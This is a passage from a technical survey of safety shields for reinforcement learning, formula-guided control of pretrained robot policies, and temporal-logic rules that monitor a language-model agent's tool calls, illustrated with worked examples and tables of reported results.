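| 0 | Stays | Stays | Deleted in round 1 | Deleted in round 1 |
| 1 | Stays | Stays | Stays | Deleted in round 1 |
| 2 | Stays | Stays | Stays | Deleted in round 2 |
| 3 or more | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |

The second round deletes d = 2, v = 3 because braking there leads to d = 0, v = 2, which is no longer in the set. In every remaining state, the car has at least v(v − 1)/2 metres left, the distance it covers while braking as hard as it can. The shield permits an action only if it leads to one of these states. At v = 2, it therefore permits only braking when d = 2, but also permits holding when d = 3.

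A shield allows an action only if every possible outcome leaves the agent in a state from which it can still avoid breaking the safety rule. Researchers treat this as a game in which the environment always picks the worst outcome, and call the set of such states the winning region. If the rule depends on history, each state of the game also includes the state of the automaton built from the rule's formula.

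*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between one and two litres a second, and up to one litre a second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because six more litres could flow in before the valve may close. This calculation uses only the limits on the flows, with no probabilities. It also ignores the heater, whose energy use the agent is learning to reduce.

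Blocking actions can enforce "always" but not an open-ended "eventually". For example, a car that never leaves its parking space breaks no safety rule, but it never reaches its destination either. The shields in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) come close to enforcing "eventually" by also blocking actions that lead to dead ends. The agent is then certain to reach its goal if it keeps trying every permitted action, but there is no limit on how long this takes.

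### Before or after the choice

Shields began in hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced them to protect circuits too complex to verify completely. One of the paper's examples is a traffic light controller for a highway and a farm road. Its code for optimising traffic may be elaborate, but only a few rules are critical, such as never showing green to both roads. A shield, which is a small circuit attached to the controller's output, can enforce these rules whatever the rest of the design does.

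An earlier method halted a program that was about to break a rule, but a traffic light has to keep running. The shield therefore corrects the output at once, and changes as little as possible so that the design keeps its other useful behaviour. Once a violation becomes unavoidable for some possible future inputs, the shield may depart from the design's output for at most k consecutive steps. If a second violation occurs during this recovery, the shield stops minimising its changes and enforces only the critical rules.

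Alshiekh and colleagues applied shielding to reinforcement learning. They prove that their shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then cause a violation. They also describe two places to put the shield. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from, so it needs a learning algorithm that accepts such lists. A post-shield replaces the agent's choice if it is unsafe, so it works with any algorithm and can also protect an already trained policy, including a large pretrained one.

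A post-shield complicates learning, however. If the policy proposes holding speed at d = 2, v = 2 and the shield brakes instead, the learner has to assign a reward to the proposed action, even though it was never taken. It can punish the proposal, which discourages it but doesn't guarantee that the final policy will avoid it. Or it can assign the reward that braking earned, which gives the policy no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that in both cases the shield must stay in place after training.

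Shields can also speed up learning. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to cross a grid patrolled by an adversary. The shielded agents quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded ones kept getting caught and earned little reward throughout. In a second grid, with slippery tiles beside lava, the unshielded agents learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava. These results are averages over five runs on small grids, where the shield had an exact model.

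### When some risk is unavoidable

Suppose the car's brakes sometimes fail for a step. In the worst case they fail at every step, so the calculation above deletes every state in which the car is moving. The shield then only allows the car to stand still. Probabilistic shields avoid this by allowing actions that carry a limited risk.

Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of an action as the probability of a violation if the agent takes it and then behaves as safely as possible. Their shield permits every action whose risk does not exceed a threshold. They write that the shield provably enforces this threshold, which is true for each action, but the risk over a whole run can be higher. Suppose a robot passes through 20 doorways and can take each one slowly, with no risk, or fast, with a 1% chance of hitting someone. With a threshold of 1%, the shield permits the fast option every time, because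 the calculation assumes that the robot will be careful afterwards. A robot that always goes fast hits someone in 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, of runs.

An ideal shield would make every policy safe and never interfere with a policy that was already safe. The classical shield does both when no risk is acceptable. But in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP in which no shield can do both.

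Their proof uses a risk limit of 50%. A coin toss sends a robot into the left or the right room, and each room offers one safe action and one that is certain to cause a crash. A policy that crashes in only one of the rooms has a risk of 50%, which is acceptable, while a policy that crashes in both has a risk of 100%. Suppose the robot is in the left room and proposes the crashing action. The shield receives only the history of the current run, which doesn't show what the policy would have done in the right room. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with an acceptable policy whenever the policy would have chosen the safe action in the right room. If it permits the action, the same reasoning requires it to permit the crash in the right room too, so a policy that crashes in both rooms gets through.

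Any shield must therefore assume something about the paths not taken. The paper's "optimistic" shield assumes the safest behaviour there, and in this example it permits both crashes. The "pessimistic" shield assumes the worst and blocks both. A "saturated" shield permits the crash in only one room, and permitting anything more would make it unsafe.

Heck and colleagues use a log of an agent's choices to build shields that approach this third kind. They add one choice at a time and keep it only if the shield as a whole remains safe. A shield can also grow during use, but only between runs. If it were updated during a run, it could permit the left crash in a run that went left and the right crash in a run that went right. Each updated shield would be safe by itself, but the overall risk of a crash would be 100%.

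The table shows results for agents trained only for reward, with a 20% limit on the probability of reaching a bad state. The per-step shield permits an action if it raises the risk by no more than a fixed amount.

| Task | Risk without a shield | Classical shield | Per-step shield | Shield built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 47.9% | 0% risk, 77.1% of actions permitted | 47.9% risk, all permitted | 9.7% risk, 90.8% permitted |
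| Drone delivery, small grid | 24.0% | 0% risk, 20.7% permitted | 24.0% risk, all permitted | 20.0% risk, 65.6% permitted |
| Drone delivery, large grid | 91.2% | 0% risk, 16.0% permitted | 13.9% risk, 91.5% permitted | 20.0% risk, 74.3% permitted |

On two of the tasks, the per-step shield blocked nothing and exceeded the limit. On the third, it was safer and more permissive than the shield built from a log, but this was not guaranteed.

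### Models learned from data

Any shield's guarantee is a theorem about a model. It holds for a real machine only if the model includes everything that can happen, the sensors reveal enough about the machine's state, the program identifies that state correctly, and a safe action is always available.

A classical shield can use a coarse model, but the model must include every behaviour of the real environment. If the water in the tank ever rose faster than the model allows, the guarantee would no longer hold. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, such an event counts as a win for the shield, which permits every action from that point on. A designer who wants the system to shut down instead has to add that response separately.

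A probabilistic shield also needs accurate probabilities, which are usually estimated from data. If a car's brakes work in all of 100 tests, the obvious estimate of their failure rate is zero, and a shield based on it would assume the brakes never fail. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimate with a confidence interval and assumes the worst probabilities within the intervals. A 95% interval for the brakes' failure rate extends to 3.6%. If the model contains 1,000 such probabilities and there must be 95% confidence that all the intervals are correct, each interval has to be wider, and the one for the brakes extends to about 10%.

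Their shield gives the agent a budget for the risk of a violation. With each action, the agent must declare what its budget will be in each possible next state. The shield checks that the average of these declared budgets, under the worst-case probabilities, does not exceed the current budget. In the two-room example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5. Before the coin toss, it can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, or the reverse, but not 1 to both.

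The declaration supplies the information about the other room that was missing in Heck and colleagues' proof. With it, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can prove that every policy their shield permits is safe and that, under some conditions on the model, the shield permits every safe policy. The earlier result still holds because it concerns shields that receive only the history and the proposed action.

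The tests covered two versions each of three small environments, including a Pacman game, with between 10 and 20,000 samples of every action in every state. Shields based on simple estimates often missed the required level of safety when the number of samples was low or moderate. The robust shields met it throughout, but with few samples they earned less reward, and one Pacman version needed more samples before a shield could be built. Each safety figure comes from evaluations of only 15 episodes, so the proof is stronger evidence than the tests. The samples also came from a simulator, and collecting them on a physical car would require driving it at the wall many times.

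Even many samples can't prove that an event never happens. If the model's structure is unknown, the method has to assume that every possible event has at least some minimum probability, so that enough samples would probably include it.

### Learning the way back to safety

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) takes a different approach to unknown environments, training two policies at once, one for the task and a backup trained only to avoid violations. At each step, the program estimates the risk of taking the task policy's action and then following the backup policy. If this risk exceeds the limit for that step, the backup policy acts instead. The learner gives the rejected action a value of zero, so the task policy learns not to propose it again. The rules can be any regular safety properties, which are those whose violations a finite automaton can recognise. These include every safety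 rule in LTL.

Goodall and Belardinelli limit the risk of the whole run by giving each step its own limit, with the step limits adding up to no more than the limit for the run. If the limit for all 20 doorways is 5%, an even split allows 0.25% per doorway. This blocks every fast passage, even though five fast passages would have a combined risk of only 4.9%. They acknowledge that an even split is typically too cautious, and describe a less cautious version that subtracts only the risk of an immediate violation from a running budget.

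They state that the total risk stays within the limit if the backup policy's risk at the start is also within it, but this needs a further condition. Suppose a run has two steps, a total limit of 5% and a limit of 2.5% per step. At the first step, every action carries an unavoidable risk of 4%. That exceeds the step's limit, so the backup policy acts, with a risk of 4%. At the second step, the task policy proposes an action with a risk of 2.4%, which the shield permits. The total risk is 1 − 0.96 × 0.976, or about 6.3%, which is above the 5% limit. In general, the total risk is at most the backup policy's risk at the start plus the sum of the step limits, so the original statement is correct when the backup policy starts with no risk.

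If the designer knows the transition probabilities, the guarantee applies from the first episode. If the program estimates them, the guarantee applies only after the agent has tried every action in every state often enough. The required number of tries grows with the square of the ratio between the look-ahead and the tolerated error, so a look-ahead of 10 steps and an error of 0.01 give a factor of a million. If the program learns the risks directly, without a model, the guarantee applies only once learning has converged. In the last two cases, the agent can break the rule while it learns. All three versions assume that the danger of an action becomes apparent within a fixed number of steps, as it does when a car can no longer stop before the wall.

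In tests on small environments, the method reached the required level of safety in almost all cases. It fell short mainly in the larger of these environments. Goodall and Belardinelli also compared the version with known probabilities to ProbShield, which divides the risk among the possible next states.

| Environment | Required safety | RECREG, safety | RECREG, return | ProbShield, safety | ProbShield, return |
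|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | 95.1% | −21.4 | 99.0% | −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 100% | 1.00 | 97.8% | 0.93 |
| Colour bomb | 99% | 99.7% | 26.3 | 98.5% | 19.0 |
| Small Pacman | 99% | 99.7% | 0.995 | 99.3% | 0.966 |

The two results below the requirement fall short by less than the reported margins of error. In theory ProbShield can reach the best possible safe policy, but RECREG earned more reward in all four environments. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the many extra choices an agent must learn to make when using ProbShield.

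They also tried a neural-network version on the video game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine rescues divers. One rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. This version earned the highest returns of the methods compared and had few violations. But its predictions come from a learned model of the game, so its guarantee depends on that model being accurate.

### Identifying the state

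A shield looks up the current state in a table, so a program has to translate the machine's measurements into a state of the model. In Pranger and Könighofer's tool, the user writes this translation by hand. Suppose the car is 0.6 m from the wall at speed 2, and the program rounds the distance to 1 m. The table lists d = 1, v = 2 as safe because the car can still brake from there, but braking from 0.6 m would take the car 0.4 m into the wall. The program should therefore round distances down and round speeds up. The car's true position would then be translated to d = 0, v = 2, an unsafe state that the shield would have kept the car from reaching.

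Sometimes the measurements fit several states. Carr and colleagues track every state the agent could be in, given its observations and actions so far, and permit an action only if it is safe in all of them. If the car is moving at speed 2 and its sensor can't distinguish 2 m from 3 m, the shield permits only braking, because holding speed is safe only at 3 m.

Updating the list requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. The model may contain transitions that never occur in reality if the shield only has to prevent violations. But if the shield also has to keep a goal reachable, the model must contain all the possible transitions and no others. For example, if the model includes a door that doesn't exist, the shield could permit a move into a room that has no other exit.

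Carr and colleagues also gave some agents the list without a shield. The list helped these agents learn, but they still made unsafe choices because it describes where the agent may be, not where its next action will lead.

### Having a way out

Every state in the winning region has a safe action by construction. But the machine has to start in that region, and a push or a modelling error can take it outside. Pranger and Könighofer's tool then permits the actions with the lowest risk, which is reasonable, but those actions may exceed the risk threshold by any amount.

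Deadlines raise the same problem, because a robot that is too far from its charger has no action that gets it there in time. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* uses a control barrier function, a number that is zero or above while the robot can still meet its requirement. For a single moving target, the number is the time left, τ, minus the longest time the journey could take:

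$$b = \tau - \frac{\text{distance} + u_{\text{target}}\,\tau}{u_{\max} - d_{\max}}$$

Here u_target is the target's top speed, u_max is the robot's, and d_max is the most that disturbances such as wind can slow the robot. Suppose a charger 20 m away can move at 0.2 m/s, the robot can move at 1 m/s, disturbances can slow it by 0.2 m/s, and 60 seconds remain. In the worst case the robot has to cover 32 m at 0.8 m/s, which takes 40 seconds, so it has 20 seconds to spare. When there are several targets, the program finds an order in which the robot can visit them all in time and uses the smallest of the resulting margins.

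At each step, an optimisation program finds the smallest change to the policy's action that keeps b from falling too fast. The permitted rate of decrease is proportional to b, so the robot can explore freely when it has plenty of time but must head for the target when it has none to spare. If no action within the robot's speed limit meets this condition, the program relaxes it by a slack ε, which carries a large penalty in the optimisation. The paper proves that the robot is then late by at most ε/γ, where γ is the constant of proportionality. But the optimisation determines ε, so this doesn't set a limit on lateness in advance.

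In simulation, a robot had to visit one of two moving chargers in every window of 90 steps, while earning its reward in a different area. Its satisfaction rate for the formula during training was 99.56%. With two randomly moving targets and a moving charger, the rate was 95.2%. The paper describes the failures mainly as slightly late arrivals, which may be acceptable for a survey flight but not for a drone whose battery runs out at the deadline. The robots in these tests could change direction instantly, so a car or an aircraft would need a different calculation of the longest journey time, which the paper leaves for later work.

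### Removing the shield

A policy trained behind a shield may never learn what the shield prevents. If the car's policy always proposes holding speed at d = 2, v = 2 and the shield always brakes instead, the car never crashes during training, and the policy would drive it into the wall if the shield were removed.

Carr and colleagues instead fade the shield out gradually, so that the policy encounters dangerous choices while it can still learn from them. Their agents kept most of the benefit and learned to imitate the shield. This approach suits cases where the shield was stricter than necessary and an occasional violation would be unfortunate but not dangerous. Where a violation could injure someone, fading out the shield gives up the guarantee it was meant to provide.

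### Why shields are little used

Researchers have studied shields for more than a decade, but few people who train agents use them. Pranger and Könighofer blame two practical obstacles. First, the software for building shields did not integrate well with the software for training agents. Tempest, which they say is the only available tool for building shields for probabilistic environments, ran from the command line and produced a lookup table that users had to read into their own Python programs. Second, somebody has to write the model in a specialised language and include everything relevant to safety and nothing else. Most people who train agents do not have this expertise.

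Their new library, TempestPy, largely removes the first obstacle. A user supplies a model, a formula and a threshold, then adds the resulting shield to a standard training program with a few lines of Python. To address the second obstacle, they provide grid worlds that the software automatically translates into models, so each model matches its environment by construction. The tool still has to list every state explicitly, which restricts it to small models.

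This account comes from the tool's developers rather than from a survey of people who decided against shields, but the remaining work supports it. A hospital corridor has no source code from which to generate a model, so someone has to decide how fast a child can run, how often the brakes fail and which of the robot's measurements matter. The shield's guarantee depends on those decisions.

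## Steering pretrained robot policies with formulas

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into robot actions. It learns mostly by imitating recorded demonstrations, before anyone knows which rules will apply in a particular home or hospital. Retraining it for every new rule would be too expensive. Building a shield is also hard, because nobody can list every state of a kitchen seen through a camera.

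An STL predicate needs a distance or an angle, but a VLA receives pixels. It usually outputs a short list of future actions, called a chunk, without the positions those actions will lead to. A program has to predict those positions to evaluate a formula on the chunk.

Many VLAs produce their chunks by flow matching. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) describes the process for π0.5, a widely used model. The model starts with random numbers and refines them, typically in ten steps, into ten actions. Diffusion policies work similarly but add a little fresh noise as they go. In both cases, a program can alter the chunk while the policy is forming it.

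### Following the robustness gradient

Zoellner, Manganaris and Paleja (2026), in *Temporal Logic Guidance for Action-Only Diffusion Policies with World Models*, steer a diffusion policy in this way without changing its weights. They train a separate network, called a world model, to predict the next state from the current state and an action. At each refinement step, the world model predicts the states that the current chunk would produce, one action at a time. A program calculates the robustness of those predicted states, differentiates it back to the actions, and shifts the chunk towards higher robustness:

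$$a^{k-1} = \mu(a^k, s, k) + \lambda\,\nabla_{a^k}\,\rho(\varphi, \hat s) + \sigma^k\varepsilon$$

Here $a^k$ is the chunk with k refinement steps left, μ is the policy's own refinement, $\hat s$ is the sequence of predicted states, λ is the strength of the guidance, and the last term is fresh noise. Shadowing does less harm here than it might. Even if only the worst predicted moment has a nonzero derivative, the gradient reaches every earlier action through the world model, because all of them contributed to that moment.

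In the test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a can and drop it into a box. The formula required the can to stay within 5° of upright. Zoellner and colleagues also tried ranking, which samples several chunks and executes the one with the highest predicted robustness. Each method had 50 runs:

| Method | Average tilt | Runs that violated the formula | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 8.51° | 84% | 100% |
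| Ranking | 8.42° | 82% | 98% |
| Gradient guidance | 1.93° | 4% | 100% |

The improvement is far too large to be due to chance, although two violations in 50 runs are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 14%. Ranking helped surprisingly little. The original policy kept the can upright in 16% of runs, so choosing the best of eight complete runs would succeed about 75% of the time. But ranking chooses one chunk at a time, and all the chunks sampled at a given moment may tilt the can. The gradient can change a chunk into one the policy would rarely have proposed.

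The guidance depends on the accuracy of its world model. If the model wrongly predicts that a movement keeps the can upright, the gradient will lead the policy towards that movement. In this test the predictions were accurate over the length of a chunk, but longer formulas need longer predictions. If the rule is to reach a charger within a minute and the program predicts only one second ahead, the gradient pulls the robot towards the charger, whatever lies between them. Zoellner and colleagues suggest predicting the next state of the formula's automaton instead of the next physical state, but they have not tested this.

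The same kind of intervention can enforce a barrier function. English and colleagues did this with π0.5, which then avoided collisions in 82.8% of simulated runs and had a task success rate of 81.6%. With a filter that corrected each finished action instead, the rates were 77.9% and 68.1%. The program read the obstacles' positions from the simulator.

### Removing actions from the choice

Some navigation policies choose from a short list of actions, such as moving 0.2 m ahead or turning 30°, by giving each a probability. *SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025) adapts a technique that makes language models produce valid code by ruling out invalid next words. It predicts where each action would take the robot and sets the action's probability to zero if the move would violate the formula.

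A softer version keeps every action available but favours those with higher robustness r. It adds β exp(αr) to an action's score before the scores become probabilities. Suppose two actions start with equal scores and have robustness 0.1 and −0.1. With α = 10 and β = 1, the robot still chooses the violating action about 9% of the time, and a run of ten such choices has about a 60% chance of at least one violation. Kapoor and colleagues defend the softer version by arguing that the motion model may be wrong, so an action that looks slightly unsafe may be safe.

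*SafeDec* handles only safety formulas, such as staying out of a region or not returning to one. A deadline for reaching the charger requires looking further ahead, because a single step away from the charger doesn't violate the formula. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (Yüksel and Aksaray, 2026) therefore adds a backup policy designed only to satisfy the formula. For each possible action, the program simulates taking it and then following the backup policy until the formula's horizon ends, and removes the action if the simulated run doesn't satisfy the formula. If three actions have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the program removes the first, the others rise to 0.75 and 0.25. This is the smallest change to the policy's probabilities that excludes the failing action, as measured by KL divergence, a standard way to quantify the difference between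 two distributions.

The robot will provably satisfy the formula if the motion model is exact and the backup policy can satisfy the formula from the start. In simulated houses, three pretrained models were told to find a laptop. The formula also required the robot to visit three regions within 180 steps and stay out of two others. The unmodified models never satisfied the formula, since they had no information about it. With the filter, all 200 runs satisfied it for each of six combinations of model and backup policy.

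That result follows from the proof, because the simulator moved the robot exactly as the model predicted. The more informative result is how much the filter reduced task success. SPOC, a model trained only by imitation, found the laptop in 81.5% of runs without the filter, but in 71.5% or 59.0% with it, depending on the backup policy. The success rate of FLaRe, which had further training by reinforcement learning, fell from 100% to 99.0% or 95.5%. Yüksel and Aksaray attribute SPOC's larger drop to the filter taking robots into situations unlike their training data, which policies trained only by imitation handle poorly.

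The pretrained model needs no retraining, but in these experiments the researchers trained the backup policy by reinforcement learning on the formula. A new rule would therefore still require training a network, though one much smaller than the pretrained model. The program also needs the robot's true position and a map of the house.

### Giving the formula to the policy

A policy can instead receive the formula as an extra input and learn to follow it. *Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds such an input to π0.5. The user still gives the task in English, and the formula adds requirements on how the robot carries it out.

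An encoder turns the formula into a graph with one node for each operator or predicate. An "always" node records its time window, and a predicate node records the quantity it tests and the threshold. Information then passes from each part of the formula to the operator that contains it. The encoder averages the nodes into a single list of numbers, which another layer converts into tokens that the VLA takes as input alongside the image and the instruction.

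The encoder first learns what formulas mean by training on recorded trajectories alongside a second network, which encodes the trajectories. The two networks' outputs are used together to predict a trajectory's robustness for a given formula. To predict this well, the encoder has to represent thresholds, time windows and the way clauses combine. The researchers discard the second network after this training.

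The VLA learns from runs that a monitor has labelled. Wang and colleagues began with 3,000 simulated quadcopter flights through ten warehouses, covering six tasks that each required the drone to reach several regions in order. They generated formulas from 90 templates, with predicates that limited the drone's three coordinates. The monitor calculated the flights' robustness against these formulas, so the same flight could be a good example for one formula and a bad example for another.

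In the first stage of training, the policy imitates 8,886 runs, each accompanied by a formula it satisfies. These examples don't show the policy what to avoid, so the second stage uses 13,494 pairs of runs. The runs in each pair share a task, formula and warehouse and start from nearby positions, but one clearly satisfies the formula and the other clearly violates it.

This second stage is a form of preference training, a method also used to adjust language models. Write ℓ⁺ and ℓ⁻ for the policy's average error in reproducing the actions of the satisfying and violating runs. The same symbols with "ref" are the errors of a frozen copy from the end of the first stage. Training moves the margin

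$$\Delta = \beta\big[(\ell^+_{\text{ref}}-\ell^+) - (\ell^-_{\text{ref}}-\ell^-)\big]$$

towards a fixed target instead of making it as large as possible. But the policy can increase this margin while getting worse at both runs. If all the errors start at 0.10, and ℓ⁺ then rises to 0.12 while ℓ⁻ rises to 0.20, the bracket is 0.08, although the policy now imitates the good run less accurately. A further penalty therefore applies whenever ℓ⁺ exceeds its reference value.

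The tests used formulas from training, formulas with new thresholds and time windows, and formulas with new structures. Each cell gives the percentage of runs that satisfied the formula, followed by the percentage that completed the task:

| Method | Formulas from training | New thresholds and windows | New structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 without the formula | 41.3 / 90.5 | 50.0 / 93.9 | 56.8 / 89.3 |
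| Imitation of satisfying runs only | 61.7 / 87.2 | 59.5 / 91.2 | 64.5 / 85.2 |
| Imitation plus robustness as an objective | 76.2 / 68.5 | 71.1 / 75.9 | 77.5 / 68.6 |
| The same, with double weight on robustness | 78.8 / 45.0 | 72.1 / 47.4 | 81.8 / 42.0 |
| Logic-VLA | 82.0 / 89.0 | 74.8 / 92.2 | 82.0 / 87.5 |

Satisfaction rose by 24.8 to 40.7 percentage points, while task success fell by at most 1.8. A policy that had never received the formulas satisfied about half of them, so many were easy. On formulas with new thresholds and windows, training removed about half of the violations.

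The rows with robustness as an objective are evidence of a problem with average robustness that earlier examples showed only by calculation. When the robustness objective had double weight, the policy's average robustness was two to three times that of Logic-VLA, but the policy satisfied the formulas no more often. It gained larger margins than the formulas required and failed more than half of its tasks. Preference pairs don't reward extra margin once a run clearly satisfies the formula.

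The training procedure seems to matter more than the graph. When Wang and colleagues instead added the formula as text to the English instruction and kept the same two training stages, satisfaction was 66.5% on formulas from training and 70.1% on formulas with new thresholds and windows. The graph therefore adds 15.5 points on the training formulas but only 4.7 on the new ones.

Logic-VLA also suggests a way to train policies that see only images to follow formulas about physical state. The monitor needs true positions to label the training runs, but the trained policy needs only its cameras and the formula. In principle, a simulator could label runs by the robot's distance from people, and the policy could learn to judge that distance from images. The experiments did not test this, because the formulas concerned only the drone's own position. Such labels would also teach the policy to imitate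 runs that satisfy the formula vacuously.

Between 18% and 25% of Logic-VLA's runs still violated their formula. The lowest robustness in each group of tests ranged from −1.62 to −3.79, which was better than the original policy's −5.80 to −9.11 but a clear violation. All flights were simulated, and the simulator moved the drone by updating its position directly.

### Formulas in place of instructions

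In *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions*, published in November, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the English instruction entirely with a formula, such as "eventually, the cup is on the tray and the drawer is closed". Their system, TL-VLA, receives the formula as a graph that records which object fills each role. Its network starts as a general vision-language model and trains on robot data to predict actions. During this training, part of the graph's encoding learns to match the meaning of the corresponding English instructions, and another part preserves the formula's order and structure.

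The main test, CALVIN, asks a simulated arm to complete five subtasks in a row in an unfamiliar setting. Each method had 1,000 such sequences:

| Network's earlier training | Form of the task | Average subtasks completed | All five completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General images and text | English | 3.485 | 48.6% |
| General images and text | Formula | 2.685 | 30.8% |
| Also robot data | English | 3.610 | 53.5% |
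| Also robot data | Formula | 3.578 | 54.5% |
| Also robot data, with the graph training | Formula | 3.800 | 62.3% |
| Logic-VLA, adapted to this test | English and formula | 3.686 | 54.2% |

Replacing English with a formula made the general network much worse and made almost no difference after ordinary robot training. It improved results only with the training designed for graphs. CALVIN also gives the robot one subtask at a time, so it doesn't test whether a policy can follow a long formula. Other methods with redesigned vision and action components average 4.28 to 4.53 subtasks.

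Explicit order helped more in LIBERO-Mem, where TL-VLA completed 65% of 200 trials and a policy with English instructions completed 45%. In one task, which required swapping two bowls using an empty plate, TL-VLA succeeded 60% of the time and the English-instructed policy 5%. The formula listed the stages, which the short instruction left implicit. A longer instruction might also have helped the English-instructed policy.

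The hardest test gave a simulated Panda arm 128 new formulas with deadlines, alternatives and obstacles. TL-VLA satisfied 18.75% of them in a single attempt, compared with 4.17% for the English version. With 256 attempts, the figures were 59.64% and 36.98%, but an evaluator judged the attempts afterwards and counted a formula as solved if any of them satisfied it. A robot could benefit from the extra attempts only if it could predict which one would succeed, and that again requires a reliable model of its actions' effects. Liu and colleagues trained each policy once and tested only in simulation.

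Because formulas depend on history, a policy that follows them from camera images may also need memory. *GraF-VTA* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a trajectory planner the formula's graph and a short history of images, with less detail for older ones. On the Panda formulas, adding the history raised success within 256 attempts from 53.91% to 62.50%. With a simulated car that replanned as it moved, the planner solved 64.06% of the tasks within 1,024 attempts, compared with 27.34% for an adapted Logic-VLA.

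### Writing the formula first, then planning from it

*STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) does not use a VLA. A vision-language model, GPT-5.4, reads the instruction and writes an STL formula using a fixed list of predicates. A program then splits the formula into subtasks, such as opening a drawer, picking up an object and placing it inside. Every subtask keeps all the "always" clauses, so a rule about avoiding an obstacle applies throughout.

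A conventional planner finds a path for each subtask. A controller then chooses the next movement ten times a second by weighing closeness to that path, smoothness and a smoothed robustness over the next 1.6 seconds. If a safety clause fails or a deadline passes during the run, a monitor sends the formula, recent images and the record of robustness values back to GPT-5.4 for a new plan.

In one test, a ketchup bottle stopped a drawer from closing. The system recovered in 11 of 20 trials when it had a record showing that the drawer had stuck in the same position, compared with 4 of 20 without the record.

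Torshizi and colleagues also created 49 manipulation tasks with added constraints, such as staying out of a region or waiting before acting. They compared *STeP* with two alternatives. One was SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model. The other kept *STeP*'s planner and controller but had GPT-5.4 write a cost function instead of a formula.

| Method | Completed the task | Violated a constraint | Completed it without a violation |
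|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 35% | 53% | 14% |
| Cost function instead of a formula | 27% | 55% | 20% |
| *STeP* | 88% | 20% | 80% |

The comparison with SmolVLA is uneven because *STeP* read the objects' positions from the simulator. The version with a cost function had the same information but also failed most of the basic tasks, so the formula seems to have improved planning in general, not only how often the robot satisfied the constraints. On standard tasks without added constraints, *STeP* succeeded 82% of the time and π0.5 97%. When the researchers moved objects or changed the task, *STeP* succeeded in 54–89% of runs in five of six settings and 16% in the other, while π0.5 never exceeded 38%.

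*STeP* is the only one of these systems with reported results from a physical robot. A UR3e arm had to avoid areas of a table, sort objects, share its workspace and handle fragile items. A depth camera and an object-labelling system supplied the object positions. In all four categories, the arm completed more tasks without a violation with *STeP* than with the cost-function version. The largest gain was 45 percentage points, for fragile items.

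The controller can still give up some robustness to stay close to its path, so it can violate the formula even when the positions are correct. It also looks only 1.6 seconds ahead. Torshizi and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can wait if it is early but can do little to catch up if it is late.

### What each method promises

| Method | What it needs while the robot runs | How far ahead it applies the formula | Guarantee for a single run |
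|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient guidance | The current state and a learned world model | As far as the world model predicts | None |
| Filter with a backup policy | The true position, a map and an exact motion model | To the end of the formula's horizon | Satisfaction, if the backup policy can satisfy the formula from the start |
| Logic-VLA | Camera images and the formula | No prediction at run time; training uses whole runs | None |
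| *STeP* | Positions of the relevant objects | Whole task when planning, 1.6 seconds when moving | None |

A higher satisfaction rate may be enough for a style preference, such as keeping a can upright. But an 82% rate would be unacceptable for a rule about keeping away from people, because a user can't tell beforehand which runs will break the rule. Only the filter offers a guarantee for each run, and its drawbacks are greatest when the policy tends to act against the formula. A policy already trained to follow the formula should need fewer corrections, so a filter could work well on top of a system like Logic-VLA.

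If the distances came from a camera instead of a simulator, the filter would have to allow for estimation errors, as vision-based monitors do. If the bounds on those errors hold with 95% probability, the filter can no longer guarantee that every run will satisfy the formula.

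## Temporal rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, which are programs that, for example, look up an order, send an email or issue a refund. The model writes each call as text, another program runs it, and the model reads the result before choosing its next step. The agent's trajectory is therefore a log of calls and results. Temporal logic suits these logs because many workplace policies concern the order of actions, such as "no refund before the identity check succeeds".

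### From a call to a verdict

Let *refund* be true when the agent calls the refund tool, and *verified* when an identity check returns a matching customer. The rule is then

$$\neg\text{refund}\;\,W\;\,\text{verified}$$

W is the "weak until" operator, so a conversation without a refund needs no identity check. Here is a short log:

| Step | Call | Result | True propositions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
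| 0 | Check identity, postcode 10115 | No match | None | Undecided |
| 1 | Look up order 31 | Kettle, $42 | None | Undecided |
| 2 | Check identity, postcode 10117 | Customer 8 | *verified* | Satisfied |
| 3 | Refund order 31 | Done | *refund* | Satisfied |

Steps 0 and 2 call the same tool, so the labelling function has to read the results to tell them apart. If the agent had requested the refund at step 1, no continuation could have satisfied the rule. A program between the model and its tools can block such a request before the refund tool runs. Unlike the shields for cars and robots, this shield doesn't need a model of an action's consequences, because the call itself violates the rule.

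However, once a check has succeeded, the rule permits every later refund, including one for another customer's order. A better rule would require the customer found by the check to own the refunded order. Plain LTL has no variables for customers or orders, so either the labelling function must make this comparison or the rule needs a richer logic.

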